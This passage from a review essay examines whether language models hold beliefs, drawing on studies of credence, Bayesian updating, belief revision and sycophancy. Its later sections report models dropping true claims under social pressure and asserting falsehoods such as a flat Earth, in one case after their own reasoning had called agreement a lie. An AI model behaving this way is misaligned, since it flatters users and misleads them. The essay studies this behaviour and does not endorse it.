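They estimated α and β from two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third. They then estimated them in two fields, such as kidney disease and the game Werewolf, and predicted decisions in the third. Finally, they changed both the wording and the field at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Separate habits for screening patients and voting out werewolves would not be expected to transfer like this. The predictions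 for the weaker models got considerably worse.

The weaker models also answered equivalent questions differently, which is a kind of incoherence. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a rule that amounted to the same thing. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since a cautious person might also treat a bet differently. Of three models they examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated thresholds best, while Gemma 3 4B was far off. They conclude that even weak models can have degrees of belief, in the sense that one hidden number influences all their answers, but do not reliably convert that number into probabilities.

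For the best models, a single stated probability keeps over 90 per cent of the predictive power, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.50. If the other fifteen answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 92 per cent. Smolin and Wilder also repeated the test of Yamin and colleagues with *z* in place of a single report. For the highly capable models, the decisions contained less than 5 per cent further information about the truth, in relative terms. This suggests that the earlier failures came partly from noisy reports, although Smolin and Wilder also tested newer models.

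Pal and colleagues may have found such a large gap partly because of the models they tested. Their best were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Smolin and Wilder's results improve steadily with capability. The questions also differed, and Smolin and Wilder let the models reason before every answer, whereas one of Pal and colleagues' confidence measures allowed only "T" or "F". Pal and colleagues also compared each bet with a single report, so a model that consistently stated probabilities on the wrong scale would have looked inconsistent. Nobody has yet asked the newer models the Metaculus questions with several reports per question, which would show how much of the gap remains.

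### What a good prediction leaves open

These experiments all use small, self-contained problems. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that decisions about one unknown with two possible values are a very limited part of what language models do. They chose such problems because decision theory gives exact predictions for them, and they say the next step is to study longer tasks.

The more serious limitation is that all their questions mention the unknown. A patient's risk of kidney disease has to affect the answer to "Should this patient be screened for kidney disease?", or the answer would be arbitrary. A doctor who believed that a patient had the disease would also be careful about prescribing certain painkillers, even if no one mentioned kidneys. Ramsey's traveller likewise uses what he knows about the road to decide when to set off and which shoes to wear. Testing whether a model uses a belief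 in this way requires tasks that do not mention the claim, like those of Slocum and colleagues.

Another objection is that something can predict a system's answers without being a belief. A short program could calculate a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and weight, then answer all sixteen questions by comparing the result with the stated threshold. One hidden number would predict its decisions perfectly, and the program would do better than any language model, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill.

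Smolin and Wilder reply that they are evaluating beliefs purely as a way of predicting behaviour. They add that their *z* is more than a statistical convenience, because it has to relate to decisions as a belief would and has to work on questions and fields that were not used to fit it. Some philosophers hold that this is all there is to belief. Smolin and Wilder quote a version of this view, interpretationism, from Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

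On his blog, Wilder is more explicit that predictability alone is not enough. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he requires that we can predict a system by treating it as an at least somewhat rational agent that believes what it should, given its purposes and information. He thinks some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because strange enough beliefs and wants could explain any behaviour. The risk calculator meets even this requirement, but only for its one subject. Like a thermostat, it can't connect its result to anything else. If a user explained that the blood pressure reading came from a different patient, its output wouldn't change.

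### Weights or instance

If a number inside a model functions as a belief, that belief must belong to something, which could be the weights, a persona or a single instance. Wilder asks whether a model that plays characters with conflicting views is one agent with incoherent beliefs or a platform that runs several agents.

Smolin and Wilder looked for an answer by branching the models' reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each field without committing to a probability. In one Werewolf case, the model takes the position of a player called Alex and judges whether another player, Jamie, is a werewolf. Two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, and Jamie has not yet spoken. In one stretch of reasoning, the model might rely only on the one-in-three chance this implies, while in another it might treat Jamie's silence as suspicious. The researchers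 sampled five stretches of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times from the end of each, which gave 25 answers per case and 750 per model in each field.

Typically, around half of the variation in the model's probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning it had already written. The share would be 100% if the reasoning fixed the answer completely, and zero if answers that followed the same reasoning were no closer together than answers that followed different reasoning.

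The measure is relative, so half of the variation could mean answers that differ by 2 percentage points or by 40. A further experiment shows that the differences mattered for decisions. Smolin and Wilder wrote 20 stretches of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. They then predicted some answers from others, given after either the same stretch or a different one about the same case. Predictions from a different stretch still had some success, so instances with the same weights tend to agree. Predictions from the same stretch were generally better, sometimes much better.

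Both the weights and the instance seem to contribute to a belief. All instances of a model share what it learned in training, such as how often werewolves keep quiet. But one instance may conclude through its own reasoning that Jamie is probably a werewolf, while another reaches the opposite view from the same evidence. Averaging over all instances to get a single credence for the model can produce one that no instance holds. If six jurors are certain that a defendant is guilty and six are certain that she is innocent, their average credence in her guilt is 0.5, though no juror is in doubt. The instance's own credence is the better candidate for a map in Ramsey's sense, because the instance makes the decision.

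People's views also depend on how their thoughts happen to run, and someone who considered Jamie's case on two different days might reach different conclusions. But they would usually remember the first conclusion and have to reconcile it with the second. Two instances of a model can reach opposite conclusions at the same moment, and neither has a conflict to resolve unless someone passes text between them. The experiment used only two models, neither among the strongest in the study, and stronger models may vary less from one stretch of reasoning to the next. It also did not test settled facts, such as that Paris is in France, where the reasoning presumably makes little difference.

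A researcher may want to find out whether a model lied when it told a user that Jamie is harmless. If she asks about Jamie in a new conversation, she learns what the weights tend to produce, which may differ from what the instance that spoke to the user had concluded. She can instead copy the conversation up to and including the suspect statement and ask there, but the model may repeat the statement only to stay consistent with the text. It is cleaner to copy the conversation only up to the point just before the statement, so that the context window contains the instance's reasoning but not the possible lie.

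## Response to evidence

A belief is responsive to evidence if relevant evidence changes it in the right direction and by a fitting amount. Two instances of a model can reach different credences about Jamie because their reasoning ran differently. They can also differ, and should, because one has more evidence. If one instance's context window contains a report from a player who saw Jamie sneaking out at night, that instance should be more suspicious of Jamie than the other.

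Changing an answer easily is different from responding to evidence. Converse's voters often changed sides, but apparently at random. A chatbot that reverses its answer whenever a user writes "Are you sure?" also changes often, although the question supplies no evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for how well assistants keep track of a user's opinions, distinguishes between revision caused by external evidence and drift caused by the model's own bias. Counting how often a model changes its answer cannot distinguish revision from drift. A test has to present evidence relevant to the claim and include a standard for how far the model's credence should move.

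### Bayes' rule

Suppose Sydney has a credence of 0.2 that there is beer in the fridge. Her flatmate opens the fridge door, and from the next room she hears glass clink. She thinks she would hear this 80 per cent of the time if there were beer, and 20 per cent of the time if there were none, because jam jars clink too. The sound is therefore four times likelier if there is beer. Bayes' rule gives her new credence in terms of odds, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

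odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Her odds before were 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1, which is a credence of 0.5.

Statisticians call the number 4 in this example the Bayes factor. It measures the strength of the evidence, but Sydney's final credence also depends on her initial one. If her credence had been 0.02, the same clink would have raised it only to about 0.08. Psychologists call ignoring the initial credence base-rate neglect. The rule also accounts for overlap between pieces of evidence. A second clink should change Sydney's credence very little, since whatever clinked the first time is still in the fridge. A shop receipt for beer is separate evidence, and with a Bayes factor of 4 it would raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.8.

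Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares the shifts that models made with the shifts that Bayes' rule required, and scores each model by the correlation between them. Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the score and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But a model that always shifted its log-odds by twice the required amount would get a perfect score, because correlation ignores scale.

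The slope of the line relating a model's belief shifts to those prescribed by Bayes' rule shows whether the model updates by the right amount. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked Llama 3.1 70B through repeated games and estimated its beliefs from both its activations and its statements. In the early rounds, the internal updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones, and the slope for the internal updates was about 1. It later fell below 1, meaning the model updated less than the evidence warranted.

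### The drift check

Before the fridge door opens, Sydney can calculate the credence she expects to have afterwards. The probability of a clink is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If she hears one, her credence will rise to 0.5, and if she hears nothing, it will fall to about 0.059. Her expected later credence is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.2, the same as her current credence.

Every coherent believer who follows Bayes' rule expects her future credence, on average, to equal her current one. She can expect to change her mind, but the possible rises and falls must balance. If she expected to end up at 0.3 on average, she would already have reason to move to 0.3. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale, and a predictable drift in one direction shows that something is wrong with the credences or the updates.

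The check is easy to misapply. Sydney's flatmate, who has seen the beer, can predict that her credence will probably rise, but that doesn't mean Sydney is updating badly. A single run of evidence can also favour one side by luck. A fair test therefore averages over many questions and predicts the updates using only information the believer already had, such as the starting credence.

*Martingale Score* (2025) fits a line that predicts a model's update from its starting credence. Suppose a model that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.8 on average as it reasons, and one that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.2. The line then has a slope of 0.5, whereas a coherent believer's would be flat. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, meaning that the model tends to move further towards the side it already favoured. The researchers found entrenchment in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models, on forecasts, online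 debates and reviews of scientific papers. Where the right answer was known, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. The researchers regard it as a form of confirmation bias. But a model whose first credences were too close to 0.5 would produce the same slope, because good reasoning would move most of them towards 0 or 1.

Models can also overreact to new data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares the movement in a model's beliefs with the reduction in its uncertainty. For a coherent believer, the two are equal on average when movement is measured by squared changes in credence. A model that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and back to 0.2 has moved a lot but is no more certain than before. The reasoning models in this study overreacted to measurements. Their beliefs moved most at the first step, which seems to have overwritten most of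 their prior beliefs. Later updates were better calibrated.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

Researchers can also test revision without any numbers. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Ruth Byrne had given to people in 1989. A model first receives two premises: if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she does have an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then receives one of two further premises:

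- If the library stays open, she will study late there. This is a reminder that the library may be shut, so the conclusion should weaken to "she may or may not study late".
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there. This is only another reason to go, so the conclusion should stand.

The resulting dataset, Belief-R, has 1,074 items of the first kind and 670 of the second. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. Most of the smaller open models that could handle the first two premises almost never withdrew the conclusion. Larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, did better, but models that were good at withdrawing a conclusion also tended to withdraw it when they should have kept it. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of item, and the best scored about 50 per cent, the same as a model that always kept its conclusion or always weakened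 it. Asking models to write out their reasoning hardly helped.

These models are old, and some of their errors are debatable. The premise about opening hours changes nothing in strict logic, because the first two premises still guarantee that the woman will study late. The expected answer depends on the ordinary assumption that nobody can study in a closed library, and Wilie and colleagues decided when such an assumption applied by majority vote of five annotators. A model that kept the conclusion may have failed to revise it, or may have applied strict logic. This ambiguity does not explain the opposite error, where a model gave up a conclusion that the new premise did not affect.

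### Calculating an update

Bayes' rule determines exactly how a model's credences should change in response to a list of coin tosses. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly updated as the rule requires, and that their errors came mainly from poor starting credences about the coin.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used harder problems. In one, a model classifies an unknown protein by choosing experiments and updating on the results. For every problem, the researchers generated fictional protein classes, measurements and probabilities, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models matched the correct credences exactly on the simpler problems and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they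 could run code, they came close to the correct answer even on problems where no formula gives it.

This shows that current models can apply the rule when given the probabilities. Most evidence comes without them. Sydney has to estimate how often jam jars clink, and a model that receives an eyewitness report about Jamie has to estimate how often such reports are wrong.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, therefore tested each model against its own estimates. According to Filbry and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues elicited a model's starting credences in four hypotheses and its estimates of how likely the evidence was under each, then compared its later credences with what Bayes' rule implied from those numbers. They call the difference the information processing gap. Some ways of getting a model to take in evidence left almost no gap, while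 with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

The rule of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the probabilities the models state are themselves wrong. Suppose Sydney says that a clink is four times as likely if there is beer, but it is in fact twenty times as likely because the jam jars are plastic. If she calculates from her own numbers, she gets a probability of 0.5 for beer. If she jumps to 0.8 by instinct, she contradicts what she said but comes closer to the correct figure of 0.83. A mismatch like this between a model's stated probabilities and its conclusion counts against its coherence, but it is weak evidence that the model fails to respond to evidence, because the model may respond well and only describe the evidence badly.

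### Weighing the quality of evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this skill on 96,000 biology hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Half were true according to an experiment the models did not see. A model received up to 16 results from related experiments, some closely relevant and some not, and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. To study updating, the researchers took 256 hypotheses from each of three fields and asked for a new probability after every result.

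On average, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised their credences after a supporting result, lowered them after a contrary one and changed them little after an inconclusive one. But the updates were too large. For example, if a result doubles the odds that a hypothesis is true, a model with a credence of 0.2 should move to 0.33, but a model that treats the result as quadrupling the odds moves to 0.5. The order in which the results arrived also affected the models' credences.

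The models had even more trouble judging the relevance of evidence. Compared with experts' ranking of how much the related experiments should matter, all the models gave too little weight to results for a different drug that works in the same way. Nearly all gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which are only indirect evidence about a single gene.

The final probabilities were poor. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74 per cent. Yet neither had a significantly better Brier score than always answering 0.5, partly because both generally stated probabilities that were too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and its updates became much closer to the right size. A version trained on two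 fields and tested on the third kept a sensible scale of probabilities but could not rank the new hypotheses well. Knowing how much a result should count seems to require knowledge of the subject, so this criterion partly depends on integration.

Evidence can also come from actions that nobody presents as evidence, such as a poker player's bets, which carry information about her cards. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's estimates of an opponent's hand. The estimates were closer to what the visible cards alone implied than to what the cards and bets together implied, so the model gave the bets too little weight. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as an assistant had to infer a traveller's preferences from the flights she chose over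 five rounds. Every model tested did significantly worse than a program that applied Bayes' rule. Training models to imitate that program helped.

A model may also have the right credence without tracking how much evidence supports it. Suppose one instance learns that a coin of unknown bias landed heads 6 times in 8 tosses, and another learns that it landed heads 48 times in 64. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the credence that the next toss lands heads should be 0.70 for the first instance and 0.74 for the second. Now both learn that another 16 tosses produced 4 heads. The first should drop to 0.42 and the second only to 0.65. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a test based on this difference. It also describes copying activations from a model that has processed 64 tosses into one that has processed 8, which can show whether the second then responds to new tosses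 as if it had the longer record.

### The wording of a claim

Chatbots receive much of their information as users' assertions, without supporting evidence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) studied whether the phrasing of such an assertion changes its effect. They wrote a false version of each of 3,462 facts and phrased it in 19 ways. After each false claim, they asked a model two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" A model counted as following the user only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. They used only facts that the model answered correctly without a preceding claim. They analysed 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to about 30 billion parameters.

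The table lists the wordings whose average rank across models was significantly higher or lower than chance would predict. The last column adds a judgement about whether each wording gives any reason to accept the claim.

| Wording | Example | Models followed it | Reason to accept the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" | More | No |
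| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France" | More | No |
| Formal tone | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" | More | Hardly any |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the goddamn truth" | More | No |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France" | More | No, it invites pretence |
| Named authority | "According to the World Factbook" | More | Yes, if the citation is real |
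| Another person's belief | "My brother believes" it | Less | A little |
| Uncertainty | It "might be London" | Less | A little |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Less | A little |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany", London would be France's | Less | No, it does not assert the claim |

Some of this pattern is sensible. A named reference work should count for more than the word of somebody's brother, and "might" should count for less than a flat statement. But a command or a babyish tone supplies no evidence, and both persuaded models more than most other wordings did. The supposition is different, because a model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital" may be playing along as the user asked.

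Hardly any of these wordings should matter for the capital of France. If a model's credence in London is 0.001, even a statement that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true should raise it only to about 0.02. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often, and instruction-tuned models mostly did so less often than base models, although the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 per cent more than its base version. But every claim in the experiment was false, so a model that never accepted anything from a user would have looked ideal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that false claims are not representative. A fuller test would add true claims about recent events for which the model's stored answer is out of date.

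The same design could separate the effect of evidence quality from that of tone. One user might report a large, careful trial in flat language, while another confidently reports a single anecdote. A model that weighs evidence by its quality would update more after the first message. Igoe and colleagues varied relevance but kept a standard format, and Du and colleagues varied wording but used small models, so neither experiment shows whether quality or tone has more influence on a frontier model.

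Models also weigh criticism badly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. A researcher can measure a model's confidence and then restart it with no record of its first judgement, which is impossible with a person, who remembers her stated opinion. Having already chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and reluctant to change it, although their earlier choice was not new evidence. Yet they gave far more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that supported it. If an adviser is equally reliable either way, agreement and disagreement should move the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

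### A change that ends with the conversation

Suppose a model's weights store the information that a museum is closed on Mondays. A user pastes in a notice that the museum now closes on Tuesdays instead, and the model plans her visit for a Monday. The next day another user asks which day the museum is closed, and the model answers "Monday". It is disputable whether the model ever revised its belief.

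One argument that the model did not revise a belief is that a revised belief replaces the old one. Someone who accepts the notice that the museum is open on Mondays stops thinking it is closed then, and she still knows better the next day. The model returned to the old claim as soon as the notice was gone, and its weights never changed. Similarly, the adults treated Playdough as a cookie only while the game lasted. The update therefore seems to fail Van Leeuwen's test, which requires a factual belief to guide action in every setting where it is relevant. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) raises a different doubt, arguing that successful updating can occur in a language model without any account of where causal understanding would come from. If so, correct updates within a conversation would be weaker evidence of belief than they seem.

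Forgetting a belief does not show that one never had it. A man with severe amnesia may learn at breakfast that his train is late, wait an extra hour at home, and remember none of it by lunch, but he still believed that the train was late. Wilie and colleagues similarly use "belief" for what a system currently takes to be true given its context. The instance that answered the second user had also never received the notice. Bayes' rule requires a belief to change only when the believer has the evidence, so "Monday" was the right answer for that instance.

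The comparison with pretence is the stronger of the two objections, but an experiment can address it. The adults at the picnic knew throughout that they were holding Playdough, whereas the man with amnesia had no other view about the train. A researcher could ask the first instance, outside the planning task, which day the museum really closes. She could also give it an unrelated job that depends on the closing day, such as scheduling a delivery to the museum's front desk, and then point out that the notice dates from 2015 and that the museum has since reversed the change. If the instance answers "Tuesday", schedules the delivery accordingly and returns to "Monday" after the correction, its state has responded to evidence as a belief should. If it treats "Suppose the museum closes on Tuesdays" exactly as it treats the notice, pretence is the better description.

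An instance that passes has revised its own belief, but the weights that all instances share have not changed, so corrections don't accumulate across instances. A museum guide who hears the same correction from a hundred visitors becomes increasingly sure of it, but a hundred instances that each receive it once all start from the same credence. The participants in Ross and colleagues' experiment had the reverse problem, because their impressions outlasted the evidence for them.

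Some chatbots save notes from one conversation for use in the next. A later instance that reads "the museum now closes on Tuesdays" sees the conclusion but not the original notice, so it should treat the note as testimony and ask how reliable its source was. If the first user was joking and the earlier instance believed her, the later instance could repeat the mistake without seeing the signs that might have given the joke away.

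## Holding a claim under pressure

Suppose Sydney says that the museum opens on Mondays and Bryan says that it doesn't. His disagreement gives her some reason to check, but if he repeats it ten more times, each time more loudly, he gives her almost no further reason.

Persistence means keeping a claim when someone challenges it without relevant evidence. It is compatible with responsiveness to evidence because the two concern different challenges. If Sydney has a belief about opening hours, she should keep it when Bryan shouts at her but change it if he shows her a photograph of the new hours. A model could be perfectly persistent by never changing an answer, or yield to every piece of evidence by always changing it, without having any beliefs. A good test therefore includes both kinds of challenge. Suppose model A changes 60 of 100 answers when users merely insist and 70 when they quote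 an official notice, while model B changes 5 and 50. Model B changes its answers less often, but quoting the notice has a much larger effect on it, adding 45 changed answers compared with 10 for model A.

### Certain beliefs and central beliefs

Some beliefs ought to be harder to dislodge than others. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web. Near the edge are beliefs such as that a friend lives in Germany, which the person drops on hearing that the friend has moved. Nearer the centre are beliefs on which many others depend, so giving one up would force changes throughout the web. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people do not hold propositions such as "I have hands" on the basis of evidence. He compared them to the hinges of a door, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. Without such propositions, he thought, nothing could count as evidence for or against anything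 else.

Sokol and colleagues draw on both philosophers to define a core belief. They separate certainty, how strongly someone holds a belief, from centrality, how much else would have to change if the belief were false. Sydney may be certain that she had toast for breakfast, but almost nothing else would change if she were wrong. A detective may be only fairly sure that a witness is honest, although most of her case rests on his word. Wittgenstein's hinges are the extreme case of centrality, but Sokol and colleagues also count well-connected facts as core. They chose five claims to test.

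| Claim | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Counting, measurement and all reasoning about quantities |
| The Earth is round | Navigation, time zones and astronomy |
| Evolution happened | Modern biology and medicine |
| People landed on the Moon | Much of the historical and scientific record, and trust in the institutions that produced it |
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | Where the government sits, and the reliability of maps, textbooks and news reports |

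Madrid is the least central of the five. The researchers included it as a fact that a model should be confident about.

Some researchers expect a core belief to survive even an argument that the believer cannot answer. Many people who hear Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise cannot find the mistake in it. They still believe that runners overtake tortoises, and conclude that the argument must be wrong somewhere.

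### Twenty turns of pressure

Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation the user asserted the opposite of one of the five claims, and the model rejected that assertion. The user then had up to 20 turns to change the model's answer. In these turns the user questioned whether a model can know anything, appealed to friendship and trust, exploited the model's earlier concessions and criticised its style of arguing, but offered no evidence about the claim itself. The researchers ran each combination of model and claim five times.

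A model counted as giving way if it asserted the false statement or openly withheld judgement, but not if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the claim or agreed only for the sake of argument. The appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make all eight older models give way, typically after three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted those appeals, pointing out the contradictions the user was trying to create and keeping to the claim even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way later, after the sceptical arguments or the criticism of how they argued. Typically they first conceded that their confidence came only from training data, then applied that concession to particular facts, and finally dropped the claim.

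No model kept a claim while admitting that it could not answer the argument against it, as people do with Zeno's paradoxes. The models kept a claim while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they had none. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even elementary arithmetic like a contested opinion. They take this as evidence that these five claims are not core beliefs under the conditions they tested, though a model could still have other core beliefs.

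Their measure is demanding, because they counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of the five runs. A model with an independent 1 per cent chance of giving way at each turn would get through a 20-turn conversation 82 per cent of the time, but through all five conversations only 37 per cent of the time, so the study would record a failure for most claims. The real effect was probably smaller, because turns in one conversation are not independent, and the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token every time, which makes repeated runs similar. A single failure shows that a model does not always protect a claim, but the model may still protect it nearly always, which is as much as most people could promise.

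The measure also combines withholding judgement with asserting a falsehood, which is more serious. A model that cannot check its training data has some reason to doubt what it learned from that data, so a sceptical argument might justify withholding judgement. But the same doubt applies to the claim that the Earth is flat, so the argument cannot justify asserting it. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-4o did assert it after appeals to trust. Sokol and colleagues do not report separate rates for the two outcomes.

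Sokol and colleagues tested no people, so their prediction that people would more often keep the claim while conceding the argument is untested. They also did not test peripheral claims that a model holds just as firmly, so the study cannot show whether being central gives a claim any extra protection. An earlier study by Kim and Thorne, which they cite, found that models sometimes protected central claims but often treated all claims as equally open to revision. The older and newer models are also hard to compare closely, because the user adapted the pressure to each model's resistance. Sokol and colleagues also describe the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that every conversation ran for 20 turns and in another that they stopped once a model gave way.

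### How often models give way

Benchmarks for sycophancy measure how often a model yields to pressure, and they need a baseline because models also change their answers without any. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) plants a verdict in the assistant's side of a conversation. The user then either argues for the opposite or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. At the end of its first stage of pre-training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict after the neutral remark with an average probability of 0.46. The paper therefore attributes to pressure only the abandonment above this baseline.

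More capable models change their answers less often under pressure, but they still do so. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" alone changed 4 to 11 per cent of the models' answers, and a user's explicit false claim changed 15 to 34 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 18 per cent of trials.

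Models give way much more often in longer arguments. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a confident, mistaken user who never conceded and had to make a new argument at every turn. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. The other half asked for advice based on a stereotype. A model was counted as having collapsed only if it asserted the falsehood or stereotype in its own voice and without conditions, not if it withheld judgement. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

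| Model | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 questions per model on which even the first reply lacked the correct position. The figures are also cumulative, so a chance of collapsing of about 4 per cent at every turn would be enough to produce GPT-5.6 Terra's 65 per cent after 25 turns. Few real users argue for that long, but a user may still act on a wrong answer that the model gives only once in 25 turns.

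The rates also depend on who or what does the persuading. When the researchers replaced their simulated user with four fixed follow-up messages, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20 per cent of the false claims within five turns, compared with 50 per cent with the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

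The models' positions weakened most often in response to emotional appeals, in 44 per cent of the turns that used one, compared with 22 per cent for plain contradiction and 20 per cent for fallacious arguments. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals mostly when a model was already wavering. If emotional appeals really are more effective, that counts against the view that the models believe their claims, because an emotional appeal carries no evidence about traffic lights.

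More pressure does not always have more effect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often models that process images as well as text adopt a user's false claim in their written reasoning. For Grok 4.2 Reasoning, the average rate was 37 per cent when the user pressed once and 11 per cent when the user pressed over several turns.

### Giving up a claim or only saying so

A model that outputs "the Earth is flat" may have stopped believing that the Earth is round, or it may be saying something it does not believe. People also say things they don't believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after the rest of the group had deliberately given a wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when they could write their answers in private, so many of them had evidently seen the right answer.

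Three of the four models in the table showed their chain of thought on at least some turns, and Tang and colleagues looked for the same difference there. For false claims, the reasoning still contained the correct position at the moment of collapse in 83 per cent of cases for both DeepSeek and Gemini, and in 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) also reports a split between reasoning and answer in models under social pressure.

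Tang and colleagues infer that the models choose to please the user. This explains the traffic-light case well, but a fact can also appear in a chain of thought only as a record of what the model said earlier in the conversation. Tang and colleagues ended each conversation when the model gave in, so they could not check whether it went on using the fact. One could test this by asking the model how a cyclist should stop at a red light so that the sensor detects her bike. The sensors detect metal, so advice to put the wheels over the wire in the road would show that the correct belief was still guiding the model, whereas advice to press hard on the pedals would suggest that the belief was gone.

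A long explanation of the false claim is weaker evidence that a model's belief has changed. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships fading into haze and a sun that circles overhead. Sokol and colleagues point out that people also elaborate on their beliefs, but that a model reasoning from a supposition would do the same. They excluded openly hypothetical replies but could not rule out that the model was pretending without saying so.

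Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to measure models' answers separately from their replies to persuasion. They challenged six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a social-media post was hateful. After each of up to four persuasive messages, they asked the original question again and recorded whether "yes" or "no" was the more probable answer. They then removed this exchange so it could not influence later turns. The test can therefore detect a changed answer even when the model politely disagrees with the user, or an unchanged answer when the model agrees.

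GPT-4o mini kept the right answer through all four messages on 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions but on only 43 per cent of the medical ones. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged under 4 per cent across the three subjects. Larger models did not always do better, as the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a higher average than the 72-billion-parameter one. Asking for a confidence score with each answer worsened the results in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. The opposite had been expected, because people who repeatedly state an attitude tend to hold it more firmly.

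All six models are small or old, and none is a frontier model, as the paper acknowledges. Its challenges also differ from those of Sokol and colleagues because some contained arguments, appeals to expert sources or invented statistics. A model that cannot check a medical statistic may reasonably treat it as evidence, so part of the low score in medicine could be misplaced trust in testimony. The separate question does not fully remove the pressure either, since the persuasive messages are still in the context window when the model answers it.

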